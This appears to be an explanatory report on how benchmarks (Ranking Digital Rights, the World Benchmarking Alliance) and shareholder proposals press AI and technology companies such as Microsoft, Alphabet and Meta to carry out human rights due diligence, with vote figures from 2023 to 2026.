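# Investor and Benchmark Pressure on AI Companies to Carry Out Human Rights Due Diligence

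## What human rights due diligence is, and how outsiders can ask for it

Human rights due diligence is a continuing process in which a company identifies harms to people's rights linked to its business, acts on them, tracks the results and reports. The term comes from the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, a set of 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. For an AI company, the rights at stake include privacy, free expression, equal treatment and, where police or armies are customers, liberty and life. Benchmark organisations press the large technology companies to do this work by publishing scores, and shareholders do so by putting proposals to a vote at annual meetings, but neither group can order a company to act.

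### What the Guiding Principles ask for

Under the UN Guiding Principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whatever the local law. The Principles are not a treaty and create no new obligations in international law. The responsibility of companies covers at least the core labour rights and the rights in the International Bill of Human Rights (the Universal Declaration and the two covenants that codify it). It applies to companies of every size, though larger companies and those with graver risks need more elaborate processes.

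In the Guiding Principles, "risk" means risk to the people a company may harm, whereas corporate risk managers normally worry about lawsuits, fines and lost customers. A company can handle both kinds of risk in one system, but only if that system goes beyond dangers to the company itself. The two often differ, because harming people who have no lawyers or press attention may cost the company nothing. Investors who argue from financial risk are therefore making a somewhat different case from the Guiding Principles, even when they ask for the same report.

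How much a company should do depends on how it is involved in the harm. For example, a cloud company might sell storage and speech transcription to a security agency. The agency could then intercept phone calls, store the recordings on the company's servers, transcribe them with the company's service and search the transcripts for people to arrest.

| The company's involvement | In the example | What the company should do | Remedy |
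|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It trains its own speech model on the intercepted calls | Stop | It should provide remedy or cooperate in it |
| It contributes to the harm | Its engineers, knowing the purpose, tune the service to the dialect of a minority that the agency is watching | Stop its own part, and use its leverage over the agency to reduce the rest | It should provide remedy or cooperate in it |
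| The harm is directly linked to its services | The agency uses the standard product, and the company has done nothing beyond selling it | Use its leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the contract if that fails | It need not provide remedy, but may help |

Leverage means the ability to change the conduct of whoever is doing the harm. A company has an interest in calling itself "directly linked" to a harm, because a company that is only directly linked is not responsible for providing remedy. The United Nations text gives no test for how much help or knowledge turns a link into a contribution, but it does count omissions among a company's activities. So if a company sold its standard product, then received credible reports of abuse and left the account running, its claim to be only directly linked is weaker than it was on the day of the sale.

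### One contract, step by step

**Identify and assess.** The company should start before it signs the contract, because the terms can raise or lower the risk. It lists who could be hurt (the people whose calls the agency records, but also their relatives, lawyers and journalists) and which rights are at risk. It should draw on human rights expertise and consult the people affected. In this example it can't consult the people under secret surveillance, because they don't know about it and the agency won't let the company ask them. The Guiding Principles allow the company to consult independent experts and human rights defenders instead. If it can't deal with every harm at once, it should begin with the most severe, judged by their scale, their scope and whether anyone can undo them. A wrongful arrest after a garbled transcript would probably come before a recording that the agency kept for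 too long.

The company then has to **act** on the findings, so they must reach people who can change the deal. If the assessment concludes that storage is tolerable but bulk transcription is not, the company could sell only the storage, or write into the contract a ban on bulk interception and a right to suspend the service. Neither is likely if the sales team's bonuses depend on the full contract and the human rights staff can only advise, which is why the Guiding Principles mention budgets, oversight and staff incentives. The company may also have little leverage, since the agency can move to a rival. If it has none and cannot get any, it should consider leaving, after weighing the harm that leaving would do. For example, the agency might run an emergency phone line on the same servers. If the company stays while the abuse continues, it should be able to show what it is doing to reduce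 the harm.

**Track.** Six months later, the company has to check whether the ban is working. The Guiding Principles call for quantitative and qualitative evidence, and for feedback from inside and outside the company. This can be difficult for a cloud provider, which may have promised never to look at a customer's content, but it can still count the hours of audio going through its transcription service. A jump from a few hundred hours a month to several million would be hard to reconcile with a ban on bulk interception.

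**Communicate.** Companies whose work carries a risk of severe harm should report formally on how they deal with it. The report should contain enough for a reader to judge whether the response was adequate, without endangering anyone or breaching legitimate commercial confidentiality. The security agency will probably insist that the contract stay secret, but the company could still publish how it vets such customers, how many it has turned away and how many it has suspended. A general statement of commitment to human rights would not give readers nearly enough information to judge the company's response.

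**Remedy** runs alongside these steps. Suppose a man spends three weeks in a cell because the software turned an innocent word into a threat. If the company contributed to his detention, it should provide or cooperate in a remedy, such as an apology, compensation or a guarantee that it will not happen again. It should also run or join a complaints channel for people its business may harm. Under Principle 31, such a channel counts as accessible only if its intended users know it exists. The man is unlikely to know whose software transcribed the call, so a form on the company's website would do little to help him.

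The process then starts again. If the agency asks a year later for a language model that summarises calls and ranks callers by how suspicious they seem, the company must assess that product as well.

### Impact assessments, safety tests and the law

A human rights impact assessment is a single structured study of how a product, policy or market affects people's rights. In the example, it is the document the company writes before signing. An assessment is one tool within due diligence, and a company can commission an excellent one and then change nothing. Shareholders who ask for an assessment are asking for less than due diligence, but they can more easily check whether they got it, because they can see whether a study was published.

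Safety testing differs even more from due diligence. Testers run a model on prepared inputs and measure its behaviour, such as how often it mishears a word or how often a chatbot gives dangerous instructions. Due diligence examines what the United Nations commentary calls "specific impacts on specific people, given a specific context of operations". Test results can feed into it. Error rates by dialect, for example, would show the cloud company which speakers the agency is most likely to arrest by mistake. But even a perfect score would do little to resolve the human rights concern, because more accurate transcription of intercepted calls makes the surveillance more effective.

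US federal law has no general requirement that technology companies carry out human rights due diligence, though some national laws in Europe require it of companies with enough employees there. In 2024 the European Union adopted a Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive that also covers non-European companies with large sales in the EU. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to the very largest companies and delay compliance until July 2029.

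### How a shareholder proposal works

Much therefore depends on outside pressure. Benchmark organisations such as Ranking Digital Rights and the World Benchmarking Alliance grade companies against fixed lists of questions, mostly using what the companies themselves have published. Shareholders can apply pressure more formally by filing a proposal, a request that the company prints in its proxy statement (the document it sends to shareholders before the annual meeting) and puts to a vote at the meeting. Neither benchmarks nor shareholder proposals let outsiders read the contract with the security agency.

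Rule 14a-8 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market, obliges a company to print any proposal that meets certain conditions. Under the SEC's *§240.14a-8 Shareholder proposals*, the filer must have held one of these amounts of the company's voting shares without a break:

- $2,000 for at least three years
- $15,000 for at least two years
- $25,000 for at least one year

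Shareholders cannot pool their holdings to reach a threshold, and each may file only one proposal per meeting. According to SEC guidance, $2,000 held for one year was enough to file a proposal until the SEC amended the rule in 2020. The required holdings are still tiny compared with the value of the companies, and for a new investor the waiting time is the bigger obstacle.

The proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. The board can print a reply in the same document, and the rule sets no word limit on it. The reply usually advises shareholders to vote against the proposal. The filer must offer to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after submitting the proposal. Some filers withdraw their proposals at this stage because the company has agreed to part of what they wanted, so a list of votes leaves out some of the pressure on companies and possibly some of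 the successes.

Nearly all proposals are worded as requests. Under the corporate law of many US states, shareholders may not give the board binding orders about how to run the business, and a company can leave out a proposal that is improper under state law. In its rule, the SEC presumes that a recommendation is proper unless the company shows otherwise, though it also lists twelve other grounds for exclusion. Because the proposals are requests, the vote is advisory, and even a majority would not oblige the board to act. Many proposals request a report, so a vote for one is directly a vote for disclosure and only indirectly a vote for the company to treat anyone differently.

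Support for a proposal is a simple fraction:

support = votes for ÷ (votes for + votes against)

At Microsoft's 2025 annual meeting, shareholders voted on a proposal titled "Report on Human Rights Due Diligence" (Microsoft, 2025). They cast 1,336,945,255 votes for it and 3,738,252,211 against, so 26.34 percent were in favor. That percentage excludes abstentions on another 108 million shares, which would have lowered support to 25.8 percent if counted. It also excludes about 1.14 billion shares that brokers held for clients who sent no voting instructions. Because votes are counted by share, one large fund can outweigh many thousands of small investors, and a founder can outweigh nearly everybody at a company with dual-class shares. We also can't infer shareholders' motives from the result, since some supporters may have cared about people under surveillance and others about Microsoft's exposure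 to lawsuits.

The proposal lost, by a wide margin. The percentage still had a practical effect, because Rule 14a-8 lets a company refuse a proposal on substantially the same subject as an earlier one that did badly. The test looks at the most recent vote, if that vote took place within the previous three calendar years, and at how many times shareholders have voted on the subject within the previous five:

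| Earlier votes on the subject | The company may exclude a new proposal if the latest support was |
|---|---|
| One | below 5 percent |
| Two | below 15 percent |
| Three or more | below 25 percent |

At 26.34 percent, the due diligence proposal cleared all three thresholds, so Microsoft could not use this ground to keep the subject off its next ballot. A proposal at the same meeting about censorship by generative AI won 0.69 percent, so the rule allows Microsoft to refuse that subject until 2029. Campaigners with no hope of a majority can therefore aim for 5, 15 or 25 percent. Even committed defenders of shareholder proposals accept such thresholds. In *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, written for a group of investor advocates, Lewis argues for keeping them because they prevent endless repeat votes on ideas with minimal support. However, the SEC (2026) has proposed rescinding all of Rule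 14a-8, including these thresholds. McRitchie (2026), in *Lobby Day*, a briefing against the change, says a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings.

The vote is also useless at a company whose shares the public cannot buy. Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI is now the main example. It filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Telecompaper's *OpenAI submits confidential filing for IPO* noted that it had not decided on the timing. No news of a listing had followed by early December. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported. Because of the holding periods, someone who bought $25,000 of its voting shares that day cannot file a proposal before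 November 2027, and someone who bought $2,000 must wait until November 2029. People who held voting shares before the listing may be able to file sooner. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, so its first public investors reach the one-year mark in June 2027. A benchmark organisation needs no shares and can score an unlisted company as soon as that company has published something to score.

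## How two benchmarks score companies, and what they found

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) has scored large technology companies since 2015 on their public policies about free expression and privacy. The Digital Inclusion Benchmark from the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) grades 200 technology companies on a much wider range of topics, from school internet access to carbon emissions, and includes a few questions about AI and human rights. Both groups' scores mainly measure what a company has published.

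### How RDR arrives at a score

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) scores companies on 58 indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Each indicator consists of elements, which are separate questions about the company's disclosures. Under RDR's *Methods & Standards*, a company earns 100 points for full disclosure on an element and 50 for partial disclosure. It gets 0 if the researchers find nothing, or find a document that doesn't answer the question. The average excludes questions that don't apply to the company.

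If a company's policies differ by country, RDR scores the one for its home market. Meta's privacy scores are therefore based on its policy for American users, and a user in Kenya or Germany may have better or worse protection than the scores indicate.

The review has seven steps:

1. One team collects the documents and proposes scores.
2. A second team checks them.
3. RDR staff settle the disagreements.
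4. Staff compare companies on each indicator, to make sure they have applied the same standard.
5. The companies comment on their preliminary results.
6. Staff repeat the comparison across companies.
7. RDR calculates the final scores.

At the comment stage, a company can raise its score only by pointing to a public document. If it tells RDR on a call that it ran a thorough assessment of its recommendation system, it gets no credit until it publishes something about it.

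RDR also sets a cutoff date and ignores anything later. X published a transparency report in September 2024, too late for the 2025 edition, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2025). Because of the same cutoff, the scores published in April 2025 could not reflect a more important change. Alphabet had dropped its commitments not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance that February, as Ndiwalana notes in *User data fuels Big Tech's algorithms, and there's no opting out*.

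### Eight questions about algorithms

The indicator closest to AI due diligence is G4(d), which covers whether a company assesses how its algorithmic systems affect human rights. Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) added it in 2020. The table paraphrases the eight elements in RDR's *G4(d). Impact assessment* and shows scores for two invented companies.

| Element | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses risks to free expression | 100 | 100 |
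| Assesses risks to privacy | 100 | 100 |
| Assesses risks of discrimination | 50 | 100 |
| Evaluates further when an assessment raises concerns | 0 | 100 |
| Senior executives or directors consider the results in their decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Conducts assessments on a regular schedule | 50 | 100 |
| An outside party assures the assessments | 0 | 0 |
| That party has accreditation to a human rights standard | 0 | 0 |
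| **Indicator score** | **50** | **75** |

Company A has three full answers, two partial ones and three absent, so its score is (3 × 100 + 2 × 50) ÷ 8 = 50. Company B scores 75, although no outsider has checked its work. It also doesn't have to publish detailed results. RDR's guidance asks only for a description of the process, because the results may contain sensitive information.

None of the eight elements concerns whether the company changed a product because of an assessment. The nearest is the one about executives considering the results. So G4(d) mostly covers the "identify and assess" step of due diligence and largely skips acting and tracking. (RDR scores complaints and remedy under another indicator.)

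The indicator also focuses on the rights of a company's users, which suits a social network but not a cloud contract. In the example of the intercepted phone calls, the user is the security agency, and the people on the calls may never have used the company's products. A cloud company could probably score quite well on G4(d) without considering those people at all.

A company's overall score is an average across all the indicators, so moving from 0 to 100 on G4(d) would raise it by only about two points. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of AI due diligence in particular.

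### What RDR found in 2025

The 2025 edition covered 14 companies and 43 of their services. Microsoft scored highest, at 50 percent. Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights*, a summary of the results, lists Alphabet at 49 percent and Meta at 47, with Amazon and the Russian company VK tied for last at 27.

Microsoft also scored 50 in 2020 and 2022, down from 62 in 2019 (Ranking Digital Rights' *Digital platforms*). Between 2019 and 2020, RDR added indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising, which it said lowered many companies' scores by about five points (Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary* for 2020). At least part of Microsoft's drop therefore came from the new indicators, so we shouldn't read it as a decline in the company's conduct.

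On algorithmic systems specifically, RDR found in 2025 that fewer than half of the companies conduct human rights impact assessments, and it had found the same in 2020 and 2022. The four companies moved in different directions:

- **Alphabet** started low. In 2022 RDR found no evidence of robust due diligence on its algorithms, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Google, LLC* (2022). By 2025 it had become slightly more open about assessing discrimination risks.
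- **Meta** has partially improved since 2020 on assessing risks to free expression.
- **Microsoft** got worse on discrimination. RDR found no disclosure on the topic in 2025, though the company still finished first overall.
- **Amazon** had published AI principles by 2024, but Ndiwalana found no commitment to human rights in them.

Some telecom companies scored higher on the same indicator. In the 2026 telecom edition, Ranking Digital Rights' *G4d. Impact assessment* gives Telefónica 88 and AT&T 50. Six of the twelve companies scored 0.

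OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the 14 companies that RDR chose for the 2025 edition as large digital platforms with users worldwide. RDR joined WBA in January 2024 and left in April 2026 to become an independent initiative. In *RDR embraces autonomy and community power*, RDR's leaders announced a new programme on companies that sell generative AI, so RDR may assess OpenAI and Anthropic in future.

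### The Digital Inclusion Benchmark

WBA asks about AI under an indicator that it labels D02, "Ethical artificial intelligence". According to World Benchmarking Alliance's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024), it has five elements:

- the company has AI principles that apply to the whole group
- it commits to follow a regional or international AI framework
- its principles incorporate respect for human rights
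- it carries out human rights impact assessments of the AI systems it develops or uses
- it discloses how it governs AI.

Each element is worth a fifth of the indicator's score. WBA abolished partial credit for the 2026 edition, so a company either meets an element or gets nothing for it. A company could still earn four fifths of the score with a good set of principles and a description of its AI committee, without having assessed anything.

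The impact assessment element is much harder to meet. Under the research guidance on Wikirate, an open database that carries WBA's data, the company must describe the scope of the assessment, the groups that may be harmed and the risks to them. It must also show that it consults stakeholders and keeps monitoring the system after launch. General human rights due diligence does not count as an impact assessment.

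WBA also scores every company on 18 "core social indicators", three of which follow the steps of due diligence: identifying human rights risks, assessing them and acting on them. One element requires the company to publish what its assessments found, at least in aggregate. Another requires an example, from the last three years, of something the company did because of an assessment. This requirement comes closer to measuring conduct than anything in G4(d), but the example can come from any part of the business, so a company could meet it by changing how it audits factories even if it has done nothing about AI.

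Five areas (access, skills, use, innovation and sustainable value creation) each make up 16 percent of the overall score, and the core social indicators make up the other 20 percent. D02 is one of three indicators under innovation. If the three count equally, D02 is worth 5.3 points out of 100, and the impact assessment element is worth about 1.

WBA's counts of how many companies met its main AI criteria look like this:

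| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Principles that include human rights | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Disclosed AI governance | 19 | 41 | 24 |
| Human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The first two columns come from the World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024), and the last comes from its *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. In the 2021 edition, 33 companies had principles.

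WBA tightened its criteria between the two counts, so the drop from 16 companies to 0 doesn't necessarily mean that any of them stopped what they were doing. The tighter criteria probably also explain the fall in disclosed governance. The 2026 figure does show that none of the 200 companies had published evidence of a comprehensive assessment covering its AI systems. Even the companies that claimed to conduct assessments rarely disclosed the scope, the affected groups or the findings.

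The slowdown in companies publishing AI principles is easier to interpret. The number of companies with principles rose by 19 between 2023 and 2024, but only nine companies published theirs for the first time in 2025.

### One company, two verdicts

Suppose a company says it assesses all its algorithms every year for risks to expression, privacy and equal treatment, follows up on concerns and takes the results to its board. RDR could give it 75 on G4(d). But if the company never says which systems it examined or who might be harmed, WBA would give it no points for impact assessments.

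Suppose another company publishes one excellent study of a product for the police, with interviews in the affected neighbourhoods and a plan for monitoring, but has no regular programme of such studies. WBA accepts assessments of a single case, so this company might get full credit. RDR might give partial credit on the three questions about risks and 0 on the rest, for a score of 19.

Microsoft's results look a bit like the second case. In 2025, RDR found nothing about how Microsoft assesses discrimination by its algorithms. But WBA said Microsoft's assessment of technology for law enforcement was the only one among the 200 companies that came close to meeting its new criteria. Microsoft had commissioned that study from outside lawyers after shareholders complained that government agencies were using its products to abuse the rights of Black and Indigenous people, among others. Microsoft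 has since reported a separate assessment of generative AI. How well Microsoft scores depends on whether a benchmark gives more weight to one in-depth study or to evidence of regular assessments.

The weight given to each area also affects a company's overall rank. In WBA's 2023 edition, Alphabet ranked 4th on innovation, the area that includes ethical AI, and 137th on the core social indicators, according to its WBA scorecard. Microsoft ranked 2nd on innovation, 10th on the core social indicators, and 5th overall, according to WBA's *Microsoft* scorecard. An investor who cares about due diligence should look up the individual elements and ignore the overall ranks.

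### Better documents or better conduct?

A company can raise either score by writing better documents without changing how it treats people. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are a fairly clear example. They improved more than any other company in RDR's 2025 results, mainly on governance, but all three still said nothing about government demands for censorship and user data, where some of the worst harm could occur. Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025) acknowledges that the effect of the improvements on practice was unclear.

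RDR argues that scoring disclosure against a public standard shows companies what to fix and helps investors, campaigners and lawmakers press them to fix it. It has also said that its role is not to help with "transparency washing". The argument seems reasonable, because outsiders can hold a company to a published promise much more easily than to a private one, but the benefit depends on someone applying that pressure.

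Disclosure and conduct also sometimes worsen or improve together. X eliminated its human rights team after Elon Musk bought the company, and its RDR score then fell further than any company's ever had. In 2025, RDR credited Meta with turning on end-to-end encryption by default in Messenger, which changed who could read people's messages. Neither case shows that the scoring caused the changes, though X's suggests that a collapse in disclosure can be a warning sign.

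*The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) argues that rankings help define the issue they are supposed to measure. If RDR asks about users, companies that want a better score will write about users and leave out the people on the intercepted calls.

WBA's first two editions suggest that publishing the scores had almost no effect in the first year, even on a disclosure that is easy for a company to make. In 2020, WBA found that 14 of 100 companies had public AI principles. When it checked the same 100 a year later, it found 15, with Adobe the only addition.

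A comparison with companies in general doesn't settle the question either. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), a study with UNESCO, covers almost 3,000 companies across 11 sectors. According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, 72 percent reported no AI impact assessment at all, and 7 percent of the rest reported one on human rights, or about 2 percent of all the companies. WBA's equivalent figure in 2024, under its looser criteria, was 8 percent. But WBA scores technology companies, many of which build AI systems, and they would probably be ahead even if no one scored them.

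The effect of regulation is better documented in at least one case. In 2022 China began requiring companies to file basic information about recommendation algorithms that could sway public opinion. Alibaba responded by explaining the principles behind its main algorithms to users, and its assistant AliGenie then scored highest on algorithmic transparency among the four voice assistants that RDR assessed. RDR attributes the Chinese companies' wider gains to both the government's crackdown on the technology sector and pressure from international investors, but it is impossible to tell from its results how much each contributed.

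### What investors did with the scores

WBA set up the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI in 2022, after the disappointing second count. Its investors use the benchmark data to decide what to ask companies, then approach them privately. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors managing $11.3 trillion, according to WBA's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). That total includes all the assets they manage, only part of which is invested in the companies they contact.

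In its first phase, the coalition asked 44 companies to publish AI principles, and 19 did so within about a year and a half. WBA describes this as a correlation, but adds that some companies privately confirmed the pressure prompted or sped up their decision. Those confirmations are probably the best evidence of influence, though WBA doesn't say how many companies gave them.

WBA counted 38 more companies with principles in September 2024 than in its 2021 edition. If 19 of those were the coalition's first targets, the other 19 came from the roughly 120 companies that had no principles in 2021 and were not on the first list. About 15 percent of that group adopted principles, compared with 43 percent of the targets. The gap is large enough to be interesting, but the comparison is crude because the dates don't match exactly and WBA added companies to the benchmark along the way.

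This still doesn't show that the investors' outreach caused companies to publish principles. Investors chose whom to contact and may well have picked companies that were likely to publish principles anyway. ChatGPT also came out two months after the coalition's launch, which gave every large technology company a reason to say something about AI. And among the original 100 companies, the number with principles had already doubled from 15 to 30 by early 2023, when the outreach was only a few months old. The coalition could test its influence by choosing at random which companies to approach first and comparing them with those still waiting.

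Since 2024 the coalition has asked for more, including human rights impact assessments of high-risk AI. It has had much less success with these requests, as the 2026 result of zero suggests. By November 2025, 52 of 76 companies had responded in some way and 31 had agreed to a meeting. Microsoft gave the investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer, while Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave only a cursory acknowledgement.

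Campaigns based on the RDR Index also drew few replies. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2025) publicly expressed dismay at the 2025 scores. The digital rights group Access Now wrote to all 14 companies with a recommendation for each, and urged Alphabet and Microsoft to conduct regular impact assessments of their algorithmic systems. By 20 October 2025 only Meta and Microsoft had replied. Meta described the remedies it already offers users, and Microsoft promised to publish a summary of a new outside review of its human rights risks.

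The largest companies can evidently ignore a low score and a polite letter. WBA now recommends that investors escalate when an influential company stays opaque and there is clear evidence of risk or harm. It suggests going to the board, naming companies that don't respond, or filing shareholder proposals.

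## Alphabet and Meta: proposals voted on where founders hold control

At Alphabet and Meta, a shareholder proposal can't win a majority if the founders vote against it. Both companies have dual-class shares. Meta's publicly traded Class A shares carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of Class B. That gives him 61 percent of the votes with roughly 13 percent of the economic interest, according to the Illinois state treasurer's proposal in Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Alphabet also has a third class with no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7 percent of the votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis on the financial data site sec-api.io.

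### Taking the founder's votes out

In 2026 the investment firm Azzad Asset Management (2026) asked Meta's shareholders to vote for a report on the company's human rights due diligence. The first row below comes from Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), which reports the voting results. The number of votes Zuckerberg holds comes from *Meta AGM Results*, a post in the newsletter Mr. CorpGov.

| | For | Against | Support |
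|---|---|---|---|
| Official count | 205,947,302 | 4,728,098,574 | 4.2% |
| Zuckerberg | 0 | 3,418,879,127 | |
| Everyone else | 205,947,302 | 1,309,219,447 | 13.6% |

The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal. Meta doesn't publish results by share class, but this assumption is very likely correct because he had 3.4 billion votes, while the proposal received only 206 million votes in favor and 35 million abstentions. The calculation also treats Meta's other directors and executives as ordinary shareholders, which probably makes little difference because they hold few votes by comparison.

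Zuckerberg cast about 69 percent of the votes on this proposal, so it would have won only about 31 percent even if everyone else had supported it. The equivalent maximum at Alphabet is about 39 percent. We should compare any result at these companies with those maximums.

Still, 13.6 percent is a heavy defeat. At Palantir, a data analytics company whose founders also have special voting shares, the filers of a 2026 human rights proposal report 56 percent support among non-insiders. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the Palantir filers excluded all insiders and the Meta figure excludes one man. But that difference is much too small to explain the gap, so founder control accounts for only part of Azzad's low vote.

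### The votes from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main AI-related human rights proposals at both companies, plus three less closely connected to AI: Meta's 2025 advertising proposal, Alphabet's 2026 data privacy proposal and Azzad's proposal. Most of the vote counts come from the companies' own published results: Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023), Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2024), Meta's *Form 8-K* (2023) and Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025), along with the 2026 filings.

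Some of the founder-adjusted figures are rougher than others, and "about" marks the roughest. Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet Regarding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives adjusted results for the two proposals the advocacy group filed. Its Alphabet figure implies that about 7.75 billion votes were removed, and the table removes the same number for Alphabet's other proposals in 2023 and 2024. Alphabet's 2025 and 2026 figures use the founders' 2026 holdings. Meta's 2023 and 2025 figures remove all Class B votes.

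| Company and year | Request (and filer, where known) | Support (%) | Founder-adjusted support (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2023 | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 18.0 | about 46 |
| Alphabet 2023 | Disclosures about algorithms | 17.0 | about 43 |
| Alphabet 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 18.6 | 48 |
| Alphabet 2024 | Report on AI misinformation (Open MIC, Arjuna Capital, Ekō) | 17.6 | 46 |
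| Alphabet 2024 | AI principles and board oversight | 7.4 | 19 |
| Alphabet 2025 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising (Shareholder Association for Research & Education, or SHARE) | about 14 | about 35 |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on data used for AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 12.4 | about 32 |
| Alphabet 2025 | Report on due diligence in conflict areas | 4.5 | about 11 |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on data used for AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 12.3 | 31 |
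| Alphabet 2026 | Report on AI misinformation (Vancity Investment Management) | 9.3 | 24 |
| Alphabet 2026 | Report on data privacy, including government customers (Zevin Asset Management) | 6.0 | 15 |
| Alphabet 2026 | Board oversight of AI (SHARE) | 3.7 | 10 |
| Meta 2023 | Human rights assessment of targeted advertising | 17.0 | 58 |
| Meta 2024 | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.5 | about 48 |
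| Meta 2024 | Report on AI misinformation (Open MIC, Arjuna Capital, Ekō) | about 17 | 56 |
| Meta 2025 | Report on data collection and advertising | 10.9 | 35 |
| Meta 2025 | Report on data used for AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 9.9 | 32 |
| Meta 2025 | Report on deepfakes in child exploitation | 6.5 | 21 |
| Meta 2026 | Report on data used for AI (National Legal and Policy Center) | 10.2 | 33 |
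| Meta 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6 | 21 |
| Meta 2026 | Report on human rights due diligence (Azzad Asset Management) | 4.2 | 14 |

All of these proposals failed. Two of them, both at Meta, appear to have won a majority of the votes that Zuckerberg didn't control.

### Advertising and misinformation

The advertising proposals asked each company to publish an independent human rights impact assessment of the systems that choose which ads people see. *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*, an entry in the proposal database of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, contains the 2025 case against Alphabet. The filers argued that advertising brought in more than three quarters of Alphabet's revenue, that targeting could worsen discrimination, and that the company had announced over 30 new ad features and products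 in one quarter without explaining what due diligence it had done on them.

The filers' best argument was probably that in 2019 Google had published a summary of an outside assessment of a system for recognising celebrities' faces. They reasoned that if Google could do that for a niche product, it could do the same for one that affects billions of people.

Google also published a civil rights audit by the law firm WilmerHale in March 2023, three months before Alphabet shareholders first voted on the advertising assessment. The audit covered the whole company, which is broader than what the filers wanted, but it is no substitute for a study of how one advertising system affects people in different countries. The filers evidently agreed, since they filed again in 2024 and 2025.

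Meta has usually answered such proposals by pointing to its annual human rights report. When a campaign group asked about that year's shareholder proposals, Meta (2023) cited the report and its human rights website. Meta has published this disclosure in each of the past four years. But Meta decides what the report covers, whereas the filers wanted an outsider to examine a product they had chosen.

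Open MIC and its co-filers asked both companies for an annual report on the misinformation risks of generative AI, their plans to reduce the harm, and how they would measure whether the plans worked. Vancity made a similar request to Alphabet in 2026. Alphabet's board replied that governance based on the company's AI Principles already dealt with the risk. Alphabet had removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance from those principles a year earlier.

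Alphabet publishes a yearly report on responsible AI, most recently in February 2026, and evaluation results for its Gemini models. These publications disclose a fair amount about risks. They respond less well to the request about measuring results, because shareholders can learn little from a model's benchmark score about how much false material people make with it.

### Cloud customers in conflict areas

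The 2025 Alphabet proposal on conflict areas came closest to the example of the security agency and the intercepted calls. According to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas at Google*, the proposal requested an independent report on how Alphabet determines whether customers' use of its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes contributes to human rights harms. It won 4.5 percent of the vote, about a third of what the advertising proposal won at the same meeting.

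Voting advice may explain some of that gap. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended supporting the advertising and AI data proposals that year but opposing the one on conflict areas. The three results match its advice, though investors may have reached the same judgement on their own.

Zevin raised many of the same concerns in a 2026 proposal on data privacy. The proposal, in Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), concerned governance gaps that could let Google's services facilitate "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" by governments. Zevin cited Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government, and argued that Google had accepted terms limiting its power to restrict how that government uses the service.

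The board answered that Google Cloud only processes data for its customers and can't use that data for its own purposes. It also listed security certifications, reports on government requests for data, and risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act, but did not mention Nimbus. Most of the response concerns protecting the customer's data, while Zevin was worried about what the customer does with it.

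### Board oversight of AI

SHARE's 2026 proposal asked Alphabet to write oversight of AI, including its risks to human rights, into the charter of the board's audit committee. The filers objected that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committee charters in October 2025, five years after adding them.

The board replied that all the directors oversee AI together and that a Risk and Compliance Committee, also created in October 2025, handles AI risks "as needed". It argued that broad charters let committees adapt as new risks appear.

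The timing seems wrong for the new committee to be a concession to SHARE, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats it as one. SHARE was complaining about charter changes made that same month, and Alphabet had already agreed in mid-2025 to create such a committee to settle a shareholder antitrust lawsuit. On the narrow question of whether a charter mentions human rights, Alphabet moved away from what the filers wanted.

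The proposal won only 3.7 percent of the vote. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) suggests that investors are reluctant to override a board without a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that some may have worried about overloading audit committees.

### Meta's due diligence proposal

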